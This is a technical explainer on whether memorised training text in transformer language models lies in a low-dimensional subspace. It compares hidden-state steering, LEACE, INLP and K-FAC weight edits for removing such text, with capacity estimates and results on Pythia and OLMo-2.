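# Whether memorised text in transformer language models lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and how the choice of rank affects its removal

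## Memorised sequences, directions and rank

A language model is a neural network trained on a large collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After training, it can continue some of those documents word for word. Authors object to this use of their books, and private people have reason to object if the text includes their phone numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to edit a trained model so that it stops reproducing memorised text but keeps its other abilities.

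Many such edits work on directions. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern in which those numbers can rise and fall together. Recall of many thousands of passages might depend on a handful of shared directions or on thousands. Anyone removing the passages must decide how many directions to delete, since too few will leave text in place and too many will damage the model. Published results differ widely. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, report that corrections using fewer than five directions did less harm than larger ones in the range where the model stays useful. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, suppressed recitation by discarding a large share of the directions in some of the model's weight matrices.

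### The test for memorisation

Most of this work tests for memorisation by giving the model the first k tokens of an n-token training passage. The passage is (n,k)-memorised if the model then produces the remaining n − k tokens exactly under greedy decoding, which means choosing the most likely token at every step. Greedy decoding makes the test repeatable, because the same prompt should always lead to the same continuation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model's most likely continuation of the first four words is the number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) state the test in the (n,k) form in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, and Zhang and colleagues use it too.

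*Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, gives an example of memorised text from Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public corpus, the Pile. The example is a 64-token piece of a news article that occurs 783 times in the corpus. With k = 32, the prompt starts at "of the shadows and into the living room" and stops near the beginning of the next paragraph, which is about press coverage of the Germanwings pilot. The model has to supply the other 32 tokens, which end mid-sentence with "extremely rare among the mentally". Merullo and colleagues prompted the open model OLMo-2 7B with 64 tokens and asked for the next 48, so their sequences are (112,64)-memorised. Counts from the two setups aren't directly comparable, because longer prompts bring out more memorised text and longer suffixes give the model more chances to make a mistake.

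*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that a match on a short suffix is weaker evidence of memorisation than a match on a long one. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff, and prompted the model with 50 tokens of each. The model reproduced a 10-token suffix for 7.54% of the training passages and a 50-token suffix for 0.74%. For the newer passages, which it could hardly have memorised, the rates were 1.84% and 0.04%, and these serve as false-positive rates. So roughly a quarter of the 10-token matches are what a good predictor would produce without memorisation. The 32- and 48-token suffixes in the Pythia and OLMo-2 work are closer to the more reliable 50-token length, but some of those matches may still not be memorised.

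The test also misses some memorised text. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the early model GPT-2 continues "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi under greedy decoding, but gives 799 digits when the prompt is "pi is 3.14159". Instead of a yes-or-no result, one can use the probability that the model assigns to the whole suffix, which is the product of its token probabilities. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that this catches every greedy match and others. The gap can be very large. For *The Da Vinci Code* and the model Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that 12.3% of the book would almost certainly appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts, whereas 68.5% of it had a probability above anything they measured in a later book by the same author. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in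 *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, instead prompt with many different snippets of a passage and record the longest stretch that the model continues correctly.

Greedy exact match is still the most common measure, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), and from here on a "memorised sequence" is one that meets it. Editing a model can remove a sequence with a 48-token suffix from the count by changing just one of those tokens, even if the model would get the other 47 right. Very small disturbances can have the same effect. When Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, re-ran sequences from a published list of text that Pythia had memorised, about 10–20% failed to match, probably because of tiny numerical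 differences in hardware and software.

Sakarvadia and colleagues report that the unedited Pythia-6.9B had memorised 89.31% of a list of sequences that earlier researchers had already extracted as memorised, and Pythia-2.8B had memorised 53.47%. The list is suitable for testing a removal method, but these percentages cannot be used to estimate how much of its training corpus, the Pile, a model can recite.

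### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model can pass the test for different reasons. Dentan and colleagues start from three categories that Prashanth and colleagues proposed in 2024. Recitation covers passages with more than five copies in the training data, such as the Germanwings article. Reconstruction covers predictable patterns. Dentan and colleagues give the example of a block of drawing commands in which only an index increases from line to line. The corpus holds two copies of it, but the model could complete the pattern almost as well without them. Recollection covers the remaining text, which is rare and has no obvious pattern. These kinds may well occupy different directions. A model that completes a numbered list is presumably using a general ability to count and copy, which no one wants to delete. Eichin and colleagues simulated training updates on Pythia models and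 found that updates from other data tend to push against recited passages, so that repetition has to keep restoring them, but run nearly at right angles to recollected ones. That would put rare memories in directions that other text seldom uses. However, the result rests on 32 sequences of each kind, and others doubt that recollection is a distinct kind. Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's attention weights (which set how much each token draws on earlier ones) and found recollected text hard to tell from the rest. Huang and colleagues examined the rare sequences that Pythia-6.9B seemed to have memorised and judged 54% of them to be templates and 21% to be variants of other text.

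A list of memorised sequences usually mixes text the model recalls with text it can produce by counting or copying, so directions fitted to the whole list may capture some counting and copying as well as recall. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) found that models memorise rarely repeated text more often when its representation varies in few dimensions, but he took that representation from BERT, a separate model. The finding is about which texts are easy to memorise, and doesn't show where the memorising model stores them or whether that storage is low-dimensional.

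### Hidden states and weight matrices

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of d numbers called the hidden state, where d is a few thousand in models with billions of parameters. Each layer computes a correction from the current hidden states and adds it to them, so information from early layers can reach later ones. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Some of the corrections come from attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier positions. The rest come from MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately. They multiply the hidden state by weight matrices, apply a simple nonlinear function, and multiply the result by another matrix to get back to d numbers. After the last layer, another matrix turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

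An edit can change a model's hidden states or its weights. Zhang and colleagues adjust the hidden state at a single layer while the model runs (layer 18 in the Pythia models) and leave all the weights unchanged. Merullo and colleagues permanently change MLP weight matrices.

A direction in hidden-state space is a vector u of length one with d entries. The dot product u·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how much of the hidden state h lies along u. A subspace consists of every weighted sum of some chosen directions. Its dimension is the number of those directions that are independent, so one direction spans a line and two independent directions span a plane. A subspace is low-dimensional if its dimension is small compared with d.

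For weights, the usual tool is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the component of its input along one direction vᵢ, multiplies it by a number σᵢ, and outputs the result along another direction uᵢ. The v's are orthogonal to one another, and so are the u's. The σ's are the singular values, in descending order, and the rank of W is the number of them above zero. Each piece has rank one and is what "direction" means when applied to weights. Strict rank is of little use for describing a trained matrix, because almost none of its singular values will be exactly zero. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 has rank three, but its first piece accounts for 99% of the sum of their squares. A piece with a tiny singular value contributes little to W as a whole but could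 still determine which token scores highest at one step of a memorised passage.

### Deleting one direction, then two

Three dimensions are enough to see what deletion does. Let u = (1, 2, 2)/3, which has length one. To project u out of a hidden state h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

For example, the hidden state a = (3, 5, 4) has length √50, or about 7.07. Its dot product with u is (3 + 10 + 8)/3 = 7, so the projection subtracts 7u and leaves (2/3, 1/3, −2/3), which has length 1. A second hidden state, b = (5, −4, 3), is as long as a, but its dot product with u is (5 − 8 + 6)/3 = 1, so the projection subtracts only u and leaves (14/3, −14/3, 7/3), which has length 7. The projection removes 98% of the squared length of a but only 2% of that of b.

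Suppose that a comes from the middle of a memorised passage, b comes from ordinary prose, and u carries recall. Then the edit works as intended on a and does only slight damage to b. But it does similar damage at every ordinary token the model processes, and these far outnumber memorised ones. An editor can avoid this by applying the edit only where the response to u is strong. With a threshold of 3, the edit would change a but not b.

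The effect of deleting a second direction as well depends heavily on which one is chosen. The direction w = (2, 1, −2)/3 is at right angles to u, and a is exactly 7u + w, so deleting w removes what was left of a, and the recall with it. This doesn't change b any further, because b has no component along w. The direction x = (2, −2, 1)/3 is also at right angles to u, but b is exactly u + 7x. Deleting x instead of w reduces b from length 7 to zero, which destroys the ordinary prose, and leaves what remains of a unchanged. This makes x a spurious direction, the term used later for one that an intervention includes although it carries no recall or also carries general ability.

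Deleting k directions at right angles to one another means subtracting the component along each. An edit that acts through at most k independent directions is a rank-k intervention. It need not be a projection. For example, the edit h′ = h − β(u·h)v measures h along u and subtracts along a different direction v, with strength β. It has rank one because every change it can make lies along v.

### Perplexity and utility

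An edit that deleted every direction would stop all recitation, and all useful output with it, so a memorisation score means nothing without a second number. Utility is the general name for what the model can still do. The commonest measure of it is perplexity, the model's average surprise on ordinary text that it did not see in training:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with perplexity 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

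Zhang and colleagues' intervention reduced memorisation in Pythia-6.9B from 89.31% to 6.96%, but raised perplexity from 19.46 to 29.15. This 1.5-fold rise means that the edited model gives the correct next token about two thirds of the probability it used to (as a geometric mean). Published results conflict on whether another method does better. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that their weight-pruning method, BalancedSubnet, reduced memorisation in the same model to 6.53% at a perplexity of 22.73, which would be better on both measures. When Zhang and colleagues ran BalancedSubnet, they got 86.73% at a perplexity of 17.15, which is hardly any suppression. Both groups report identical figures for the unedited model, so the most likely explanation is that they tuned the method differently, and any single pair of results therefore deserves some caution.

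Perplexity is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can obscure a decline in one particular ability. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested their edited model on separate tasks. Its logical reasoning was largely preserved, but it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source text.

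## What exactly could be low-dimensional

Zhang and colleagues correct a few directions in hidden states, while Merullo and colleagues discard many pieces of weight matrices, so the two results need not conflict. The claim that memorised text is low-dimensional could refer to hidden states, weights or something else. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for neural networks in general, treating low rank in weights, gradients, activations and adapters (small matrices that fine-tuning adds to the weights) as separate phenomena. For memorised text, it helps to separate five objects.

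One candidate is the span of the hidden states that occur while the model recites memorised text. Strictly speaking, this span almost never has low dimension. A thousand passages with 40 recalled tokens each give 40,000 hidden states, and slight variation among them is enough to fill all d dimensions of the model (2,560 in Pythia-2.8B). So a claim of low dimension can only mean that a few directions account for most of the variation, perhaps only because the passages share a subject or a style.

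The signal that recall is under way could also be low-dimensional. This signal is whatever distinguishes a hidden state during recitation from one during ordinary writing. It only has to indicate whether the model is reciting, whereas the recalled content determines the next token and so has to differ from passage to passage.

The weight change that stored the passages could also be low-dimensional. This change is the difference between the trained weights and the weights that the same training would have produced without the passages. Researchers can rarely measure it directly because they seldom have the model trained without them. Under plain gradient descent, each token adds a rank-one change to a weight matrix, so 40,000 tokens could add up to a change of full rank, though they need not. Balzano and colleagues show examples from four kinds of network, including an image transformer,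 in which training substantially changes only a small portion of a late layer's singular values. A low-rank change is therefore not specific to memorisation. It can also be added to a full-rank matrix, as an adapter is, and then it can't be detected from the rank of the resulting matrix.

The last object is the intervention that stops the recall. Whoever edits the model chooses its rank, which can be much smaller than the rank of what it suppresses.

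### One switch for a thousand memories

Suppose that a model has memorised the next token of 1,000 passages, and that at some layer its hidden state has 1,001 coordinates. The coordinate s is 1 if the prompt comes from any of the passages and 0 otherwise. The coordinates c₁ to c₁₀₀₀ identify the passage, so on passage 7, c₇ is 1 and the other c's are 0. On ordinary text the c's can take any values between 0 and 1. For each passage, the next layer computes

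aᵢ = max(0, cᵢ + s − 1)

and adds aᵢ times the vector of the correct next token to its output. On passage 7 this gives a₇ = 1 and zero for all the others, so the right token comes out. On ordinary text s is 0, every aᵢ is 0, and the layer adds nothing.

Now project out the direction of s. On passage 7, a₇ becomes max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the same happens on the other 999 passages. Ordinary text doesn't change at all, because s was already zero there. The five objects have these dimensions:

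| Object | Dimension in the example |
|---|---|
| Hidden states on memorised text | 1,000 |
| Signal that recall is under way | 1 |
| Content recalled | 1,000 |
| Weights that store it | 1,000 |
| Intervention that stops it | 1 |

The deleted direction had the same value on every passage, so it held no information about any of them. All the continuations are still in the weights, and setting s back to 1 would make the model produce them again.

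No one has shown that a language model has such a clean switch, but a few directions can control far more than they contain. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues deleted the directions that reveal a word's part of speech, fewer than twenty per layer, from the input to every layer of Pythia-6.9B. The model's loss on ordinary text rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by token frequency alone. Deleting the same number of random directions raised it only to 0.66. The edit ruined nearly all of the model's ability to predict text, but that does not mean its knowledge of language fits into twenty dimensions.

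The rank of other edits grows with the number of items removed. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, remove facts such as the capital of France. They record the vector that an MLP block outputs for each fact, stop the block's weight matrix from writing along any of those vectors, and refit the rest of the matrix to preserve other knowledge. Forgetting n facts blocks up to n output directions. They tested this on 50 facts at a time and switched to a different procedure for 1,000. Although their edit removes facts rather than verbatim passages, it illustrates how blocking the content itself takes roughly one direction per item. Blocking a signal that all the items share, if the model has one, might take only one direction in total.

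Gated subspace steering, the hidden-state method of Zhang and colleagues, measures the hidden state along a probe direction, which serves to detect recall. Where the response exceeds a threshold, called the gate, the method subtracts along a second direction, the steer direction. This may be closer to blocking a signal than to blocking content. If so, its low rank is not evidence that the memorised content is low-dimensional.

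### What a one-direction detector shows

A linear probe's success in detecting recitation doesn't show that recall lies along a single direction, although this is a common argument for low dimension. A probe may well be able to detect from the hidden state whether the model is reciting. It does this by computing a score w·h + b and comparing it with a threshold. For a yes-or-no label, w is a single vector however complicated the hidden states are. High accuracy therefore shows that the label is readable along w, but not how many dimensions the recalled content occupies.

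The same holds for erasing the label. LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues used on Pythia, makes the smallest edit that prevents every linear detector from beating a constant guess. They prove that this requires only one thing: both kinds of text must have the same average hidden state. With two kinds there is only one difference to remove. Let δ be the average hidden state on memorised text minus the average on ordinary text, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The edit is then

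h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

This measures h along Σ⁻¹δ and subtracts along δ, so it has rank one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that, for any binary label, LEACE removes at most one direction after whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. If the hidden states are already whitened and centred, Σ is the identity matrix, so both steps use δ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the erasing form of ordinary steering is the same as LEACE in exactly this case.

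Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives much larger counts. It trains a linear detector, projects out its direction, trains a new detector on what is left, and repeats. A two-dimensional case shows why this can take too many rounds. Suppose that hidden states are normally distributed, with variance one in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.5 between them, and that memorised text has a higher average in the first coordinate only, so δ = (1, 0). The best detector also uses the second coordinate, to cancel some of the shared variation, so its direction is (1, −0.5). Projecting that out reduces the difference in averages to (0.2, 0.4), which a second detector can still find. INLP then removes the second direction too, and nothing of the hidden state is left. LEACE measures along (1, −0.5) but subtracts along (1, 0), which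 makes the averages equal in one step and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

*LEACE* reports that INLP needed several dozen directions to hide gender, a binary label, in hidden states from the language model BERT. LEACE needed one, and the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from the edited states fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. For 18 part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a detector could still do better than always naming the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. A large count from INLP is therefore no better a measure of the dimension of memory than a count of one from a probe, because both depend on the method and the number of labels.

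LEACE's guarantee of "no linear information" covers only detectors judged by a convex loss, such as the usual training loss of a classifier. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. For example, suppose that ordinary tokens all score 0 along some direction, while 99% of memorised tokens score 0.1 and the remaining 1% score −9.9. Both groups average zero, but a memorised token outscores an ordinary one 99% of the time. Nonlinear detectors may also find differences, for instance if memorised text has hidden states with larger norms that point in all directions. A rank-one edit can therefore meet LEACE's guarantee and still leave a signal that later layers can use, because those layers are nonlinear.

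### How many directions it takes to store N associations

The opposite argument concludes that memory must be high-dimensional because the number of memories is large. It starts from the simplest way to store pairs in a matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Here the key kᵢ is the hidden state that should trigger the i-th association, and vᵢ is the vector of the correct next token. Memories of this kind date back to Kohonen's work in 1972. If the keys are orthogonal and have length one, then Wkᵢ = vᵢ exactly for every i. Each term has rank one, so N associations with linearly independent keys and linearly independent outputs give W rank N, and a matrix of width d could hold at most d such associations.

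But greedy decoding doesn't need exact outputs. The right token only has to score higher than the others. Suppose that N token vectors lie evenly spaced around a circle, and that the i-th key is the same point as the i-th token. W then only has to copy a plane from input to output, which takes rank two. The score of token j for key i is cos(2π(i − j)/N). This is largest when j = i, so all N associations come out right. The cost is a small margin over the next-best token:

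margin = 1 − cos(2π/N)

It is about 0.19 for N = 10, 0.002 for N = 100 and 0.00002 for N = 1,000. At N = 100, turning the hidden state by just over 1.8 degrees is enough to make the model output the wrong token.

So the rank need not equal the number of associations, but the circle example is somewhat misleading, because W is the same matrix whichever pairs one wants to store and so cannot contain them. The pairings are encoded in the positions of the keys. In a transformer, earlier layers compute the keys, so those layers would have had to do the memorising. A layer could therefore have a rank-two map even if the layers before it stored a very large number of associations.

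Theorists avoid this problem by choosing the key and token vectors at random, independently of the associations, so that only the matrix can store them. In this setting, *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that a rank-m matrix can store N associations when m·d is larger than N times some power of log N. The required rank thus grows roughly as N/d. The matrix can store more than d associations, the limit for exactly orthogonal vectors, because random vectors in many dimensions are only nearly orthogonal.

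Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for matrices of full rank. As N and d grow, a d × d matrix can give all N correct tokens the highest score if d² is above 2N log N, with the natural logarithm, and cannot if it is below. The logarithm arises because each correct token has to outscore its highest-scoring competitor. If the scores are scaled so that a correct token gets about 1, each competitor's score varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of about √N/d, and the largest of N such scores is about √(2 log N) times that. Setting this largest score equal to 1 gives d² = 2N log N. At d = 2,560 the limit is about 260,000 associations, a hundred times the rank of the matrix. The plain sum of rank-one pieces needs a d² four times as large for the same N.

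For lower ranks, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived a formula. Write the rank as m = κd and the load as α = N log N/d². The largest possible load is

α(κ) = ½ ∫ σ² ρ(σ) dσ, taken over the top fraction κ of singular values

where ρ(σ) = √(4 − σ²)/π, for σ between 0 and 2, is the distribution of singular values in a large random square matrix. In other words, the capacity at rank m is the full capacity times the share of the squared singular values that the top m account for. Half the directions keep about 92% of the capacity, and a quarter keep about 62%. The first directions are the most valuable, but the store has no natural cut-off after a handful of them.

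If each token counts as one association, a thousand 40-token suffixes contain 40,000. At d = 2,560 the formula then gives a rank of about 93, far below 40,000 but also far above five. This figure is rough, because Giorlandino and colleagues proved that the rank is sufficient, but proved it necessary only in a simplified version where every key has its own set of competing tokens. In their experiments, matrices of moderate size stored somewhat more than the theory predicts. The formula also assumes that the rank grows in proportion to d, and they note that the simplified and real versions differ when the rank is fixed, so the formula can't establish exactly how much five directions could hold.

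A larger worry is that the theory gives every key a different output, while real passages repeat tokens such as "the" and the comma. According to Nichani and colleagues, the capacity of a single matrix may fall as low as d when keys share outputs. MLP blocks are also nonlinear, and they found that the number of associations in a two-layer network with m hidden units can grow roughly as m·d.

They then trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. The number of facts a model could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total parameter count. On one fixed set of facts, models could make up for having fewer MLP parameters by having more attention parameters. The rank of any one matrix is therefore an uncertain guide to the rank of the whole store of facts. Merullo and colleagues, whose curvature edit works on MLP matrices,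 also think memorisation in real language models is probably highly distributed.

### Counting bits

Five directions of a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix could hold about 92,000 bits if each parameter stores about 3.6 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training GPT-family models on uniformly random data, which a model can only memorise. Each direction consists of two vectors with 2,560 entries each, so five directions have 25,600 parameters.

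The text to be stored is 1,000 suffixes of 40 tokens each. If each token takes 3 bits, the text needs 120,000 bits, which would fit in seven directions but not in five. Ten times as many suffixes would need 66 directions.

The 3 bits are an assumption about how much information in each token the model couldn't have predicted from its general knowledge of language. This seems reasonable for Pythia. *LEACE* reports 0.64 bits per byte for the 6.9B model, which is about 2.6 bits per token if a token averages four bytes. Zhang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 19.46 for the same model on their test text, which corresponds to 4.3 bits per token. At that rate, the suffixes would need ten directions.

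The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is less certain, because other experiments give lower ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement on another family of small transformers and got 0.78 bits. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each made-up fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Storing the same 120,000 bits would take 12 directions at 2 bits per parameter, 24 at 1 bit, and 30 at 0.78 bits. Many memorised passages occur far fewer than 1,000 times in the training data, so the lower figures may be more accurate for them.

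On any of these figures, five directions of one square matrix are too few to hold the 1,000 suffixes, but this is only an estimate. The bits-per-parameter figures are averages over whole models, and some parameters may hold more than others. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 25,600 of them could in principle hold 409,600 bits. The text may also need fewer than 120,000 bits, because passages overlap and greedy decoding requires no extra storage for tokens the model would have ranked first anyway. Five directions in each of several matrices could also be enough.

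The estimate also applies only to weights. Hidden states carry information without having to store it, and can do so in very few dimensions. Five coordinates with nine distinguishable levels each can specify any token in a vocabulary of 50,000, since 9⁵ is 59,049, and the same five can specify a different token at the next position. If later layers could read such a code, all 1,000 passages could pass through a five-dimensional subspace at one layer, one token at a time, even if the weights that store them use hundreds of directions.

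## Weight directions that carry recall

By the estimates above, five directions of one weight matrix are probably too few to store a thousand passages, so anyone who edits the weights may have to delete many more. Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire did this by sorting the directions of several matrices by how much the model's loss on its training text depends on them, then removing those that matter least.

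### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

The loss is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the correct next token, and its exponential is perplexity. Curvature measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move from their trained values in a given direction. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, a small change to the weights used to recall it can break the recall and sharply raise the loss on that passage. For this reason, earlier studies associated memorised examples with high curvature.

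The association between memorisation and sharp curvature reverses when curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose a weight direction m matters to only one memorised passage, where its curvature is 50, while a direction g matters to all 1,000 passages in a sample, with curvature 2 on each. On the memorised passage, m is 25 times as sharp as g. Averaged over the 1,000 passages, the curvature of m is only 0.05, one-fortieth that of g. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes a flat direction as one where changing the weights affects the loss on very few examples, and adds that such directions hold other rarely used patterns as well as memorised text.

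This argument holds only if different passages depend on different directions. If 100 of the 1,000 passages depended on m, m's average curvature would be 5, higher than g's, and an edit that deletes flat directions would keep it. The method therefore suits memories that are spread over many directions, and it could easily miss a single direction shared by all of them. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that memorised examples correspond to orthogonal curvature directions, but cautions that verbatim recall in large language models may involve other mechanisms and that no theory yet explains it.

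### The K-FAC edit

Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical. In OLMo-2 7B, the hidden state has 4,096 entries and each MLP block has 11,008 hidden units, so each matrix in the block contains 45 million weights. A table of how the loss responds to every pair of those weights would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), an approximation that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to make training more efficient.

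For a single token, let a be the vector that enters the matrix W, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. The gradient with respect to W itself is then g aᵀ. Multiplying this gradient by itself and averaging over tokens gives the Fisher information matrix F, which serves as an estimate of curvature. The next token used for the loss comes from the model's own predictions rather than from the text, so the calculation needs no labels. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

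F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = average of g gᵀ and A = average of a aᵀ

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of G multiplies a full copy of A. The approximation ignores any statistical dependence between inputs and gradients, but it needs only G and A, which together have about 138 million entries.

Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and let v₁, v₂, … be those of A, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …. The estimated curvature of the weight direction uᵢvⱼᵀ, which reads along vⱼ and writes along uᵢ, is λᵢμⱼ. The edit rewrites W in these directions:

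W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

This sum pairs every input direction with every output direction, whereas an SVD pairs each input direction with only one, so the sum has as many terms as the matrix has weights. The edit keeps the pairs with the largest λᵢμⱼ until their sum reaches a share ρ of the total, and sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

Take λ = (5, 3, 2), μ = (6, 3, 1) and ρ = 60%. The nine products are:

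| | μ₁ = 6 | μ₂ = 3 | μ₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 5 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| λ₂ = 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| λ₃ = 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

They add up to 100. The largest three are 30, 18 and 15, which make 63, so the edit keeps those three pairs and deletes the other six.

Six deleted pairs are not six dimensions, though. Suppose that the coefficients C are

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
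| u₂ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| u₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This matrix has rank three. The edit leaves only the 4, the 2 and the 1 at u₁v₂, which form a matrix of rank two. So deleting two thirds of the pairs lowers the rank by one. The subtracted part has rank three, the maximum for a matrix of this size. Merullo and colleagues report that their edited matrices keep full rank. The number of deleted pairs therefore can't be compared with the number of directions in an edit to hidden states.

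The example also shows a weakness in the rule, which ignores the coefficients. Deleting a pair from a fully trained model raises the average loss by approximately ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². By this formula, deleting the pair at u₂v₂, as the rule does, would raise the loss by 40.5, whereas deleting the pair at u₁v₂, which the rule keeps, would raise it by only 7.5. In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a developer posting as omrifahn gives instructions for repeating the edit on a smaller OLMo model, with target figures but no results so far. The project's overview proposes ranking pairs by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² instead. This would do less damage to ordinary text for the same number of deletions, but whether it would suppress as much recall is unknown.

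### Results on OLMo-2

Before editing the model, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text makes more use of flat directions than ordinary text does. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Both kinds of text use both flat and curved directions, but to different degrees.

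They collected K-FAC statistics for the edit from about 20 million tokens of training text. They tried values of ρ from 60% to 90% on various sets of up to three of the model's 32 layers, and settled on 60% in layers 23, 24 and 25. In each layer they edited two of the three MLP matrices, the "up" and "gate" projections, which take the hidden state as input. (This "gate" is unrelated to the thresholds that limit an intervention to certain tokens.) Since 60% was the most aggressive setting they tried, a larger deletion might have worked better.

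The edit must have deleted at least 18 million of the 45 million pairs in each matrix. It keeps the largest pairs first until they make up 60% of the total, so it keeps at most 60% of them. The true number deleted is probably much higher, because eigenvalues usually fall off quickly. If both sets of eigenvalues fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, just 0.2% of the pairs would make up 60% of the total, and the edit would delete the rest.

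The comparison method was BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia and colleagues had found the best of 17 ways to reduce memorisation. It learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a list of memorised passages and stays low on ordinary text. The curvature ordering needs no such list, though Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose ρ and the layers.

They tested all the methods on two sets of memorised text. One came from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, and used 48-token suffixes. The other was a set of 512 historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. Their results for the 7B model also include an edit based on the SVD, which they applied to a single layer:

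| | Exact recall, Dolma | Exact recall, quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The three methods perform similarly on Dolma. They differ on the quotations because no method had used these in training or tuning, and BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact. It is less clear how new the Dolma sequences were to BalancedSubnet. The paper describes them as a held-out half of a set of 1,000, but Goodfire's summary describes them as passages the methods had been trained on.

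Suffix length explains part of the difference between the two columns. An edit that introduces an error into only about 7% of the surviving sequences at each token reduces exact recall to roughly 3% after 48 tokens (0.93⁴⁸ ≈ 0.03), but leaves 56% of the sequences intact after eight. Exact recall therefore makes both methods look less effective on quotations than on Dolma, and could exaggerate how much either has disrupted a Dolma passage.

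Merullo and colleagues also measured edit distance, the share of the suffix that would have to change to turn the model's output into the original. For the K-FAC edit, it averaged 70% on Dolma and 63% on the quotations, so most outputs had diverged by much more than one token. For BalancedSubnet, it was 86% on Dolma but only 18% on the quotations. The K-FAC edit's advantage on unseen text therefore seems real.

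After many memorised prompts, the model edited with BalancedSubnet repeated the word "measure", while the model edited with K-FAC usually wrote something readable. Given the opening of the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, the K-FAC model repeated "toil and trouble" instead of going on to the fire and the cauldron, but it could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution. These are single examples, but they fit the theory, since a text that occurs often enough in the training data should depend on directions along which the loss looks curved even on average.

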